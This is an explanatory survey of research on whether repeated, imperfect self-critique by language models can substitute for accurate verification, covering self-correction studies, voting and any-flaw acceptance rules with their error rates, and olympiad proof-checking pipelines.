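# Whether Many Weak Critiques Can Replace Accurate Self-Critique in Language Models

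## What self-critique is and why its accuracy is in question

In self-critique, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, examines its own answer and reports what is wrong with it. This is appealing because people who could check the answer are scarce, and because checking a solution often looks easier than finding one. But models miss real errors and report errors that do not exist. Repeating a check, even a hundred times, takes only computing time. The question is whether many such imperfect checks, combined by a simple rule, can replace one accurate check, and for which kinds of task.

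*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. In the problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5.00, and the model must work out how much Terry spends in 30 days. The model calculated $2.50 a day and correctly answered $75. The researchers then prompted it to review its answer and find problems. The model wrote that it had made a mistake, calculated $2.50 a day again, and multiplied that by 15 (the number of packs) instead of 30 (the number of days), which gave a revised answer of $37.50. On another problem, about gift bags for a party, the same prompt led the model to change a wrong answer of $18 to the correct $24.

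### Terms, and their names in the literature

A critique is the model's written account of what is wrong with an answer, and a verdict is the accept-or-reject decision at the end of the critique. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects candidate answers, such as a prompted model, a trained scoring model, a test suite for code, or a program that checks formal proofs. Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with a ground truth, which is a standard of correctness such as an answer key or expert grading.

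A verifier's catch rate is the share of flawed answers it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since a verifier that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but also a 100% false-alarm rate. Some papers report the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of flawed answers the verifier accepts, or one minus the catch rate.

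Papers use different names for these quantities, and sometimes the same name for different quantities. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025; a different Huang) treats a correct proof as the "positive" case, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) does the same with correct solutions. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) treats a flawed answer as the positive case, which swaps the labels. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces its own names.

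| Paper | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Tang and colleagues | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 − false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Samanta and colleagues | recall | 1 − specificity |
| Luo and colleagues | error detection rate | roughly 1 − correct pass rate |

The "roughly" in the last row covers the few checks, under 1%, that time out or give no usable result.

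How far a verdict can be trusted depends on these two rates and on how many of the answers were right to begin with. Luo and colleagues studied ten terminal agents, models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they found the first complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that moment, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with the agent's own check. The agents caught an average of 61.43% of wrong solutions and passed 90.25% of correct ones. At these rates, if 30 of 100 solutions were correct, the checks would pass about 27 correct solutions and about 27 wrong ones, so only about half of those that passed would be correct. The measured share was close to that, at 51.52%.

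### Three procedures that share a name

People use "aggregation" for at least three procedures, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. One is answer voting, usually called self-consistency in papers, which samples many answers to a question and returns the most common one without critiquing any of them. It works only for answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or option letters, and not for proofs or essays.

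Combining verdicts means sampling several critiques of one unchanged answer and applying a rule to their verdicts. The majority rule accepts the answer if more than half of the verdicts accept it. The any-flaw rule, which Huang, Tang and colleagues call pessimistic verification, rejects the answer if even one critique reports a flaw.

A critique-and-revise loop alternates criticism with rewriting, so each critique examines a new text. False alarms are more dangerous in this loop than elsewhere because the model may then replace a good answer with a bad one, as it did with the yogurts.

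Mixing these up has led researchers to credit critique for gains that come from having several answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers and then answer again. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems. A single answer scored 76.7%. Debate, which uses nine responses per problem, scored 83.0%, and a plain vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. The critiques gave no benefit over counting answers, which takes less computation.

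Self-critique, in which a model judges its own answer, also differs from cross-model checking, in which a different model judges it. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from another model family. Models were more likely to accept another model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

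*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models are more lenient toward their own errors, using medical questions about images. Six models each judged every wrong answer that any of the six had given. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than the others' wrong answers, after a statistical adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were. A model could have the same blind spots when judging as when answering, or it could favor a familiar style. Whether a claim is labeled as the model's own may also matter. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested nine models on mistaken claims under different role labels, and models corrected more of them when the label presented the claim as a tool's output. If the label does matter, part of the weakness lies in how a model treats text marked as its own, rather than in its ability to detect errors.

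### Two findings from 2023

By the end of 2023, two papers had raised a specific doubt about the general hope that language models could correct themselves. Both tested models that are now several generations old, so their numbers are out of date, but researchers still use their ways of dividing up the problem.

Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could improve its reasoning without outside feedback. They used GSM8K, the multiple-choice test CommonSenseQA, and 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review available, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process once the model's answer was correct. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

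| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

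The last column shows why earlier work had looked so promising. Two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answers in the same way, and the gains disappear without them. When correct answers are protected from revision, revising can only help, and on a five-option question even replacing wrong answers with random guesses would raise the score.

Asking a model to "find problems with your answer" can lead it to report errors that aren't there, so the researchers also tried neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, an open model from Meta. No prompt raised accuracy above that of the first answer, and Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to as low as 30.5% on GSM8K. Some earlier gains from self-correction were due to unclear initial instructions. In one writing task, only the feedback prompt clearly asked the model to include all the listed concepts. When the researchers added that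 requirement to the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

The evidence that self-critique failed to help is much stronger than the evidence that it harmed the strongest models of the day. GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA was measured on 1,221 questions and is beyond doubt. But GPT-4 answered only 200 of the GSM8K questions, so its first-round drop there amounts to eight problems.

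In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) split self-correction into finding a mistake and fixing it, and tested each separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words, tracking shuffled objects and closing nested brackets. For four of the five kinds, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles. The researchers then asked five models to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.87% accuracy.

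To test repair, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake, had it rewrite that step, and let it continue from there. On the shuffled-object puzzles, this fixed 43.92% of the wrong answers and made 6.67% of the right ones wrong. Rewriting from a randomly chosen step fixed 20.39% of the wrong answers, so roughly half of the benefit came from having the mistake's location and the rest from trying again. The other four puzzles showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

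Most of the error-finding results concern cross-model checking, since GPT-4 was reading PaLM 2's solutions. When PaLM 2 checked its own solutions, its accuracy was at most 24.65%. Accuracy on flawless solutions also dropped considerably when the researchers checked every step separately instead of asking one question about the whole solution. They suggest that each extra call is another chance to report a mistake, real or not. The any-flaw rule carries the same risk of false reports.

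### What newer models changed

The claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors is out of date as a general claim, because reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are much better at finding them. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeats the error-location test with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model scored 92.0% on shuffled objects and 73.5% on nested brackets, compared with 62.3% and 17.1% for GPT-4 with the whole-solution prompt. Word sorting remained hard, with a score of 50.7%.

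Having a model review its own answer now often helps too, though unevenly. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models revise their answers without outside feedback. The clearest gains came on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula hold. Such values are hard to find but can be checked mechanically. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.64% to 93.59%, Mistral Large rose from 34.62% to 64.96%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the set from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of the questions from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the figures for Gemini Pro were 10.56% and 9.32%. In both cases, revision changed many answers but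 had little effect on overall accuracy. The study also compares revision only with a single first answer, not with a vote over an equal number of answers, which was the comparison debate failed in 2023.

Newer models do some of their checking within the first answer. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A separate self-check adds little when the model has already checked its work in the solution.

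The clear division between finding errors and fixing them has not held up on harder tasks. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions and repaired only 49.36% of the errors they detected. Samanta and colleagues had eight open models locate their first faulty step, back up and try again until they accepted their own answer. Across all rounds, the models caught 75.7% of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 25.1% of right ones. They corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the initially right ones. In later rounds, however, they rejected a growing share of the correct answers still in the loop. Samanta and colleagues still identify self-verification as the bottleneck.

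### Why numbers might help

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem showing when a group of unreliable judges can be more reliable than its members. It is the first and simplest of the theorems surveyed in the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems*. Suppose a group chooses between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Then a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows. For example, if three voters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time,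 adding voters makes the group less accurate.

Critiques can fail either condition. The one-half threshold has to hold separately for flawed answers and for correct answers. A verifier that catches 40% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones may be right about most answers overall, but a majority vote over many such verdicts would accept nearly every flawed answer. Independence is also doubtful when all the critiques come from one model, because a model that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again. Whether many weak critiques can replace an accurate one depends on how closely real critiques meet these conditions, and on whether a rule other than majority vote can work when they don't.

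## Olympiad proofs produced by repeating an imperfect checker

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students must prove their answers to six problems worth seven points each. Answer voting doesn't work for proofs, and a correct final answer can rest on a faulty argument, so the proof itself has to be checked. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had models check their own proofs repeatedly. They report that this solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest.

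### From first draft to accepted proof

The procedure is a critique-and-revise loop with a strict test at the end. One model does all the work, under different prompts.

1. The model writes a draft. The prompt puts rigor ahead of reaching an answer and tells the model to present partial results if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews the draft and tries to improve it.
3. Under a new prompt, the model acts as a contest grader. It goes through the proof step by step and writes a bug report, without trying to fix anything.
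4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that it judges mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof in light of the report. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewords the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The new version goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes five checks out of five, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious errors.

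Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning per request, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. The second step makes a new request to give the model another 32,768. Huang and Yang saw proofs improve noticeably at this stage, before any bug report existed.

The checker classifies each problem in its bug report as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error is a false statement (2 + 3 = 6) or an invalid inference (concluding A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D) that breaks the argument. A justification gap is a step that may be correct but has a missing or incomplete argument, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed. After a critical error, the checker skips everything that depends on it but still examines independent parts, such as other cases. After a gap, it assumes the step is true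 and checks the rest. One report can therefore list several separate faults for the model to repair. The classification also limits the harm from overly strict checking, since some reported gaps are steps that a mathematician would accept as they stand.

### What five passes can catch

The five-pass test is an instance of the any-flaw rule, which other researchers have measured on proof benchmarks (the subject of the next section). If a checker misses a proof's flaw half the time, the proof passes one check with probability 1/2 and five independent checks with probability 1/32, or about 3%. But if the checker always misses the flaw, the proof passes any number of checks. Real flaws are probably a mixture of these two kinds. If a checker always misses the flaws in a fifth of flawed proofs and catches the others half the time, its false-acceptance rate is 60% after one check and 22.5% after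 five, and further checks cannot bring it below 20%.

Repeating the check also rejects more correct proofs. A checker with a 10% false-alarm rate passes a correct proof five times in a row only 59% of the time. The pipeline can tolerate this because a rejected proof goes back for revision and step 4 can remove a mistaken complaint. The number of attempts is a more serious problem. Each revision of a flawed proof is a new candidate, and if each has an independent 3% chance of passing, there is a 46% chance that at least one of twenty will pass. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" per problem and do not give the number.

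How well five passes work therefore depends on whether the checker's misses are random or systematic. Huang and Yang have no figures on this, but they report from long use that the checker seldom misses critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it does miss. When the checker reports a critical error, the error may turn out to be less serious, but the passage almost always needs some revision.

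The closest published measurement, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted 1,000 olympiad proofs into four grades, from incorrect to correct, without a reference solution. It matched the human experts' grade 44.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. This isn't the catch rate of the pipeline's checker, because the prompt was different and choosing among four grades is harder than accepting or rejecting a proof. But it suggests that a single reading by this model is weak evidence of whether a proof is correct.

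### The results and the baseline

The pipeline solved Problems 1 to 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, all now several generations old. Huang and Yang report this as 85.7%, though five full solutions are worth 35 of 42 points, or 83.3%. Their evidence is the full text of the proofs rather than scores from independent graders.

They compare this with much lower scores from MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests. GPT-5 reached 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%. (*MathArena*, by Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), lists Grok-4 at only 5.0 points, or about 12%.) These scores come from best-of-N, in which a model draws N answers and submits the one a verifier ranks highest. Here each model drew 32 proofs and acted as its own verifier, comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Human graders then scored the winner, with partial credit, and MathArena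 averaged four such runs. One grader looked at some of the raw proofs and estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the tournament. The baseline therefore already includes a good deal of self-critique, so the comparison is between two ways of using it.

The pipeline differs from the baseline in its prompts, the extra round of thinking, and revision, as well as in its acceptance rule. Huang and Yang repeated the pipeline to obtain a correct solution, whereas the baseline is an average over runs. They did not match the computation used by the two methods or report how much they used. In their first experiments, they also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. It later solved both without hints, but with more computation. They conclude that the gap isolates the pipeline's contribution. That may be fair for the pipeline as a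 whole, but the gap can't show how much of the gain came from checking five times.

In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both averaged 0.0 points on Problem 2, even after choosing from 32 proofs. Either the tournament repeatedly failed to select a good proof, or there was none to select. If there was none, a better verifier would not have helped, and the extra thinking and revision must have produced the solution.

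The pipeline did not solve Problem 6, a tiling problem, with any of the three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt assumes that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, which is false because a tile can span several rows whose uncovered squares are in different columns.

Other groups have since run the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro. MathArena ran the released code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), held after the code came out. The pipeline's score would have ranked third among 434 human contestants, while the model alone would have ranked 92nd. Luong and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested it on 60 olympiad-style proof problems, and human experts graded the results. The scores below are percentages of the available points.

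| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| IMC 2025 | 57.7 | 94.5 |
| Basic set (30 problems) | 55.2 | 69.5 |
| USA olympiad 2025 (6) | 33.3 | 52.4 |
| IMO 2024, altered (6) | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| New problems (18) | 15.9 | 17.5 |

The IMC result is the best evidence for the pipeline, because the test was independent and the problems were new. But on the 18 problems that IMO medalists wrote for Luong and colleagues, the gain was about two points out of 126. Part of the reason is probably that a bug report helps a model finish a proof whose main idea it already has, but helps little in finding that idea. There must be another reason too, since the model started from about the same level on the basic set as on the IMC and gained far less. The base model also matters, as the pipeline fails with a small model, which a later section describes.

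### Contest results in 2026

Solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is no longer remarkable for an AI system. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the July 2026 IMO, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved, according to an AFP story published that month in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said that it submitted its solutions to the IMO organizers for grading and that its rules prohibited human intervention. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored the full 42 points. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 a year earlier, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

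The AFP story does not describe how any of these systems checked their proofs, so the perfect scores are not evidence for repeated self-critique in particular. A strong enough model may need little outside help. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models running in AutoFyn, a program that steers a model through long tasks, with the same models in their makers' own coding agents. On IMO 2026, AutoFyn raised the open model GLM 5.2 from 20.7 to 32.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.0, while Claude Fable 5 solved every problem either way. Since AutoFyn differs from the coding agents in many ways, the gains don't measure the value of checking alone.

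Some low-cost results depend on a selection step that no model could perform for itself. For *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem. This measures coverage, the probability that at least one of several answers is correct. A contestant would have to choose which proof to submit without seeing the scores. Researchers in 2023 avoided the same difficulty by using answer keys to decide when to stop self-correction.

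### A sixteen-pass rule and its error rates

NVIDIA's entry to IMO 2026 used a stricter version of the five-pass rule, and its makers measured the errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, a version with further reinforcement learning on proofs, and a version trained on worked examples of proving and checking (the "example-trained" version). Together they wrote 384 proofs per problem. The two specially trained versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favorable. If no proof passed, the models used the critiques to revise up to 16 of the best ones, for up to eight rounds.

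Official IMO graders marked the proofs and gave the system 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The search on those two ran until time was up, which implies that no proof of either had won all 16 votes and that the system submitted the highest-ranked proof it had for each. The contest run used 2.31 billion tokens.

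Moshkov and colleagues tested the acceptance rule separately by comparing several rules on 300 proofs from practice problems. A jury of three models from other companies supplied the ground truth.

| Who gives the verdicts | Favorable verdicts needed | False-acceptance rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
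| Example-trained version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The set contains an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates are useful for comparing rules but would differ on ordinary output. Repetition can still fall far short of what independent checks would achieve. If each check independently passed a flawed proof half the time, only 0.4% of flawed proofs would pass all eight, but in the first row the general release let through nearly a third.

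Switching to a different checker helped more than adding votes from a lenient one. The example-trained version accepted eight flawed proofs. Eight verdicts from the reinforcement-learning version eliminated six of them, while eight from the general release eliminated two. Requiring unanimity also meant rejecting four in five correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues accept this because rejecting a correct proof only delays the search and leaves the proof available for revision or as a fallback, whereas accepting a flawed one ends the search.

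They also ran each version alone on 30 practice problems, which is closer to Huang and Yang's design. A proof now needed at least 60 verdicts, all favorable, from the model that wrote it. The example-trained version accepted proofs for 21 problems, and the jury gave every one full marks. The general release accepted proofs for 23, which earned 145 of 161 points. Only five of its problems had an accepted proof after the first round, so most of its successes came from later rounds of revision. Generating more first drafts seems to add less than revising them. In another experiment, under a looser acceptance rule, doubling the reinforcement-learning version's first drafts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14.

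Repeated checking failed to detect an error in one of the 300 proofs. The proof relies on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion, but all 24 verdicts from the three versions were favorable. The jury caught this error, but on the two contest problems that the system failed, both the jury and the system's own verifier gave generous credit to proofs that the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. The true false-acceptance rate may therefore be higher than 1.1%.

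Other 2026 systems divide the checking differently. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a workflow that runs over several sessions, with separate stages for solving, reviewing and verifying. The system in *Magenta* (2026) translates its proofs into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Lean will reject an invalid symmetry argument no matter how many models miss the error. But the formal proof might leave out part of the written one or prove a slightly different statement. For IMO 2026, the Magenta team therefore added a language model that compares the two and rejects any mismatch, which means the final check still depends on a model's judgment.

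## Checking proofs by rejecting on any reported flaw

Under both Huang and Yang's five-pass rule and NVIDIA's sixteen-pass rule, a single reported flaw blocks a proof. Majority voting is a more common way to combine verdicts. Blocking on any flaw and majority voting can lead to opposite decisions from the same critiques, and the choice between them often matters more than the number of critiques.

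### Nine critics under different rules

Suppose nine critics read a proof. Each catches a real flaw 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time, and they err independently. Under the majority rule, the group rejects a proof only if at least five critics object. Only about 10% of flawed proofs draw that many objections, so the nine critics together catch fewer flawed proofs than one would alone.

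Under the any-flaw rule, a flawed proof is accepted only if all nine critics miss the flaw. This happens with probability 0.7⁹, or about 4%, so the group catches about 96% of flawed proofs. But a correct proof also has to pass all nine critics, which happens with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so the group rejects about 37% of correct proofs.

There are other rules between these two.

| Objections needed to reject | Flawed proofs caught | Correct proofs rejected |
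|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 (a single critic) | 30% | 5% |
| 1 of 9 (any-flaw rule) | 96% | 37% |
| 2 of 9 | 80% | 7% |
| 3 of 9 | 54% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 9 (majority rule) | 10% | under 0.01% |

With these critics, requiring two objections before rejecting a proof still catches most of the flawed proofs that the any-flaw rule catches, and avoids most of its false alarms. The best threshold would be different for other critics, and finding it requires a set of proofs already known to be correct or flawed.

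A theorem in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the exact effect of adding votes to a majority. If each vote independently accepts a proof with probability p, going from 2m+1 votes to 2m+3 changes the probability that the majority accepts it by

(2m+1 choose m) · p^(m+1) · (1−p)^(m+1) · (2p−1).

Every factor except the last is positive (unless p is 0 or 1), so the change has the same sign as 2p − 1. In the example, each critic accepts a flawed proof with probability 0.7, so the chance of a wrong acceptance rises from 70% with one critic to 78% with three, 84% with five and 90% with nine.

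The any-flaw rule can work with weaker critics. *Odds Law* (2026) includes a theorem for the case where a candidate is accepted only if several independent verifiers all accept it. Each favorable verdict multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by a fixed ratio, the verifier's acceptance rate for correct candidates divided by its acceptance rate for flawed ones. If each critic accepts 95% of correct proofs and 70% of flawed ones, the ratio is about 1.36, and nine favorable verdicts multiply the odds by about 15.6. If one proof in ten is correct, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 1.7 to 1, so 63% of the accepted proofs are correct. As long as the critics' errors are independent, any ratio above 1 means that each favorable verdict improves the odds, even if each critic misses most flaws.

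### Rereading the whole proof or its parts

Huang and colleagues tested the any-flaw rule with real critics in their study of pessimistic verification. They argue that repeated attempts help because finding an error is the hard part of checking a proof, and any one attempt may well fail. They also argue that false alarms are rare because a model that reports an error has usually reasoned soundly to reach it. They compared three variants.

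The simple variant checks the whole proof several times with the same prompt. The vertical variant splits the proof into chunks of a few lines and runs one check per chunk. In each check, the model still sees the full problem and proof, but it has to look for errors only in that chunk.

The progressive variant checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to a minimum chunk size. It stops after any round that finds an error. Three rounds therefore take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and a proof with an obvious error may need only one. In all three variants, the prompt tells the model to accept a proof whose only problems are minor and easy to fix, so "any flaw" here means any error the model considers critical.

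The main test set is IMO-GradingBench, the 1,000 olympiad proofs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble grading. Luong and colleagues built it from attempts by Google's internal models at 30 hard olympiad problems. Human experts scored the attempts from 0 to 7, and Luong and colleagues chose a roughly equal number from each of four grades. Huang and colleagues count only proofs that scored 7 as correct. This is somewhat unfair to the checker, because the prompt tells it to accept a proof with one minor error, but such a proof may score 6 and count as flawed.

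The second set, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. They also marked a step as incorrect if it depended on an earlier mistake. The third set, QiuZhen-Bench, has 1,054 problems from university contests and doctoral qualifying exams. Its labels come from GPT-5, so scores on it measure agreement with GPT-5.

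The main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of correct proofs accepted, which is low whenever either one is low. On all 1,000 proofs, three progressive rounds raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 0.768 to 0.833. The catch rate rose from about 66% to 81.6%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 8.3% to 15.0%.

Huang and colleagues also measured the cost per proof.

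| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | one check | 0.78 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini | twelve checks of the whole proof | 0.87 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini | three progressive rounds | 0.85 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | one check | 0.52 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | twelve checks of the whole proof | 0.77 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | three progressive rounds | 0.79 | $0.0049 |

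Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model from Alibaba, did about as well with repeated checks as GPT-5-mini did with one, at similar or greater cost. For GPT-5-mini, the progressive method gave most of the benefit of twelve full readings at a fifth of the cost.

The twelve-check result is much better than it could be if the checks erred independently. The other two GPT-5-mini scores match a 300-proof subset of IMO-GradingBench on which a single check accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs. If the twelve checks erred independently at that rate, only 38% of correct proofs would pass all of them, and balanced F1 could not exceed 0.55. The actual score of 0.87 means at least 77% passed. The false alarms must therefore fall repeatedly on the same few proofs, so the any-flaw rule rejects fewer correct proofs than the nine-critic example suggests. One possible reason for this overlap is that some of those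 proofs really are wrong.

### Majority voting over proof verdicts

On the same subset, Huang and colleagues found that the any-flaw rule improved steadily as they added checks, while majority voting barely changed. They left majority voting out of their later experiments. Two other groups had already found that it did little to improve proof verdicts.

Pandit and colleagues sampled 32 sets of step-by-step verdicts from gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, at its lowest reasoning effort, and took majority votes over 4 to 16 of them. The votes were no better than a single set of verdicts, but raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high raised its balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9 (out of 100). They suggest that checking is sequential, so spending more time on each step helps more than several rushed readings. However, they tested only the majority rule. Huang and colleagues found that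 repeated checks under the any-flaw rule improved GPT-5-mini with less compute than longer reasoning did, so the majority rule was probably at least part of the problem.

Among the 29 verifiers in the study by Pandit and colleagues, the weak ones accepted nearly everything. The scores of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only about 10% of incorrect ones. In one typical miss, another open model accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only a single input. Majority voting helps so little because a majority of critics like these would accept almost every error.

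The verifiers had written some of the solutions themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had their lowest catch rates on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's low rate on its own solutions may be due to errors that are harder to find rather than bias toward its own work.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA olympiad. The weaker model gpt-oss-120B had written the proofs, and all 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 85% of the proofs but accepted the other seven, so every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a majority vote over five judgments nor a reference solution in the prompt fixed this.

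Mahdavi and colleagues read through sampled judgments and noticed that the model had often found the mistake in at least one of them. A majority vote discards that finding, while the any-flaw rule rejects the proof because of it. They tried a method between the two, in which the model compares several judgments of the same proof and picks the most convincing. On 204 contest proofs, this raised the share of gpt-oss-120B's accepted proofs that were correct from 46% to 54%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 99% to 91%.

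They also tested a strict version of the any-flaw rule, in which the model divided each of 429 proofs into steps, judged the steps one by one, and passed a proof only if every step passed. The published scores imply that the catch rate rose from about 92% to 99%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 21% to 64%, and overall accuracy fell. Progressive checking also examines parts of a proof, but it did far less damage. It never divides a proof into parts smaller than a set minimum, and its prompt includes an instruction to overlook minor slips. The two studies also used different models and standards of correctness, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most.

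A grading prompt can be as strict as a voting rule. Mahdavi and colleagues tried the grading prompt from Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline on the 204 contest proofs, again with gpt-oss-120B. The model rejected 55% of the correct proofs, and 94% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a more lenient prompt, it rejected fewer than 1% of the correct proofs, but fewer than half of those it accepted were correct. Both results used a majority vote of five. Adding the any-flaw rule to the stricter prompt would presumably reject even more correct proofs.

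### Whether the complaints are sound

Under the any-flaw rule, one mistaken complaint is enough to reject a correct proof, even if the other critics find no flaw. Huang and colleagues therefore reviewed by hand a sample of proofs that progressive checking had rejected but the human graders had given full marks. They sorted the complaints into critical errors that the graders had missed, minor errors, and nonsense.

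| Checker | Complaints reviewed | Nonsense | Minor errors | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
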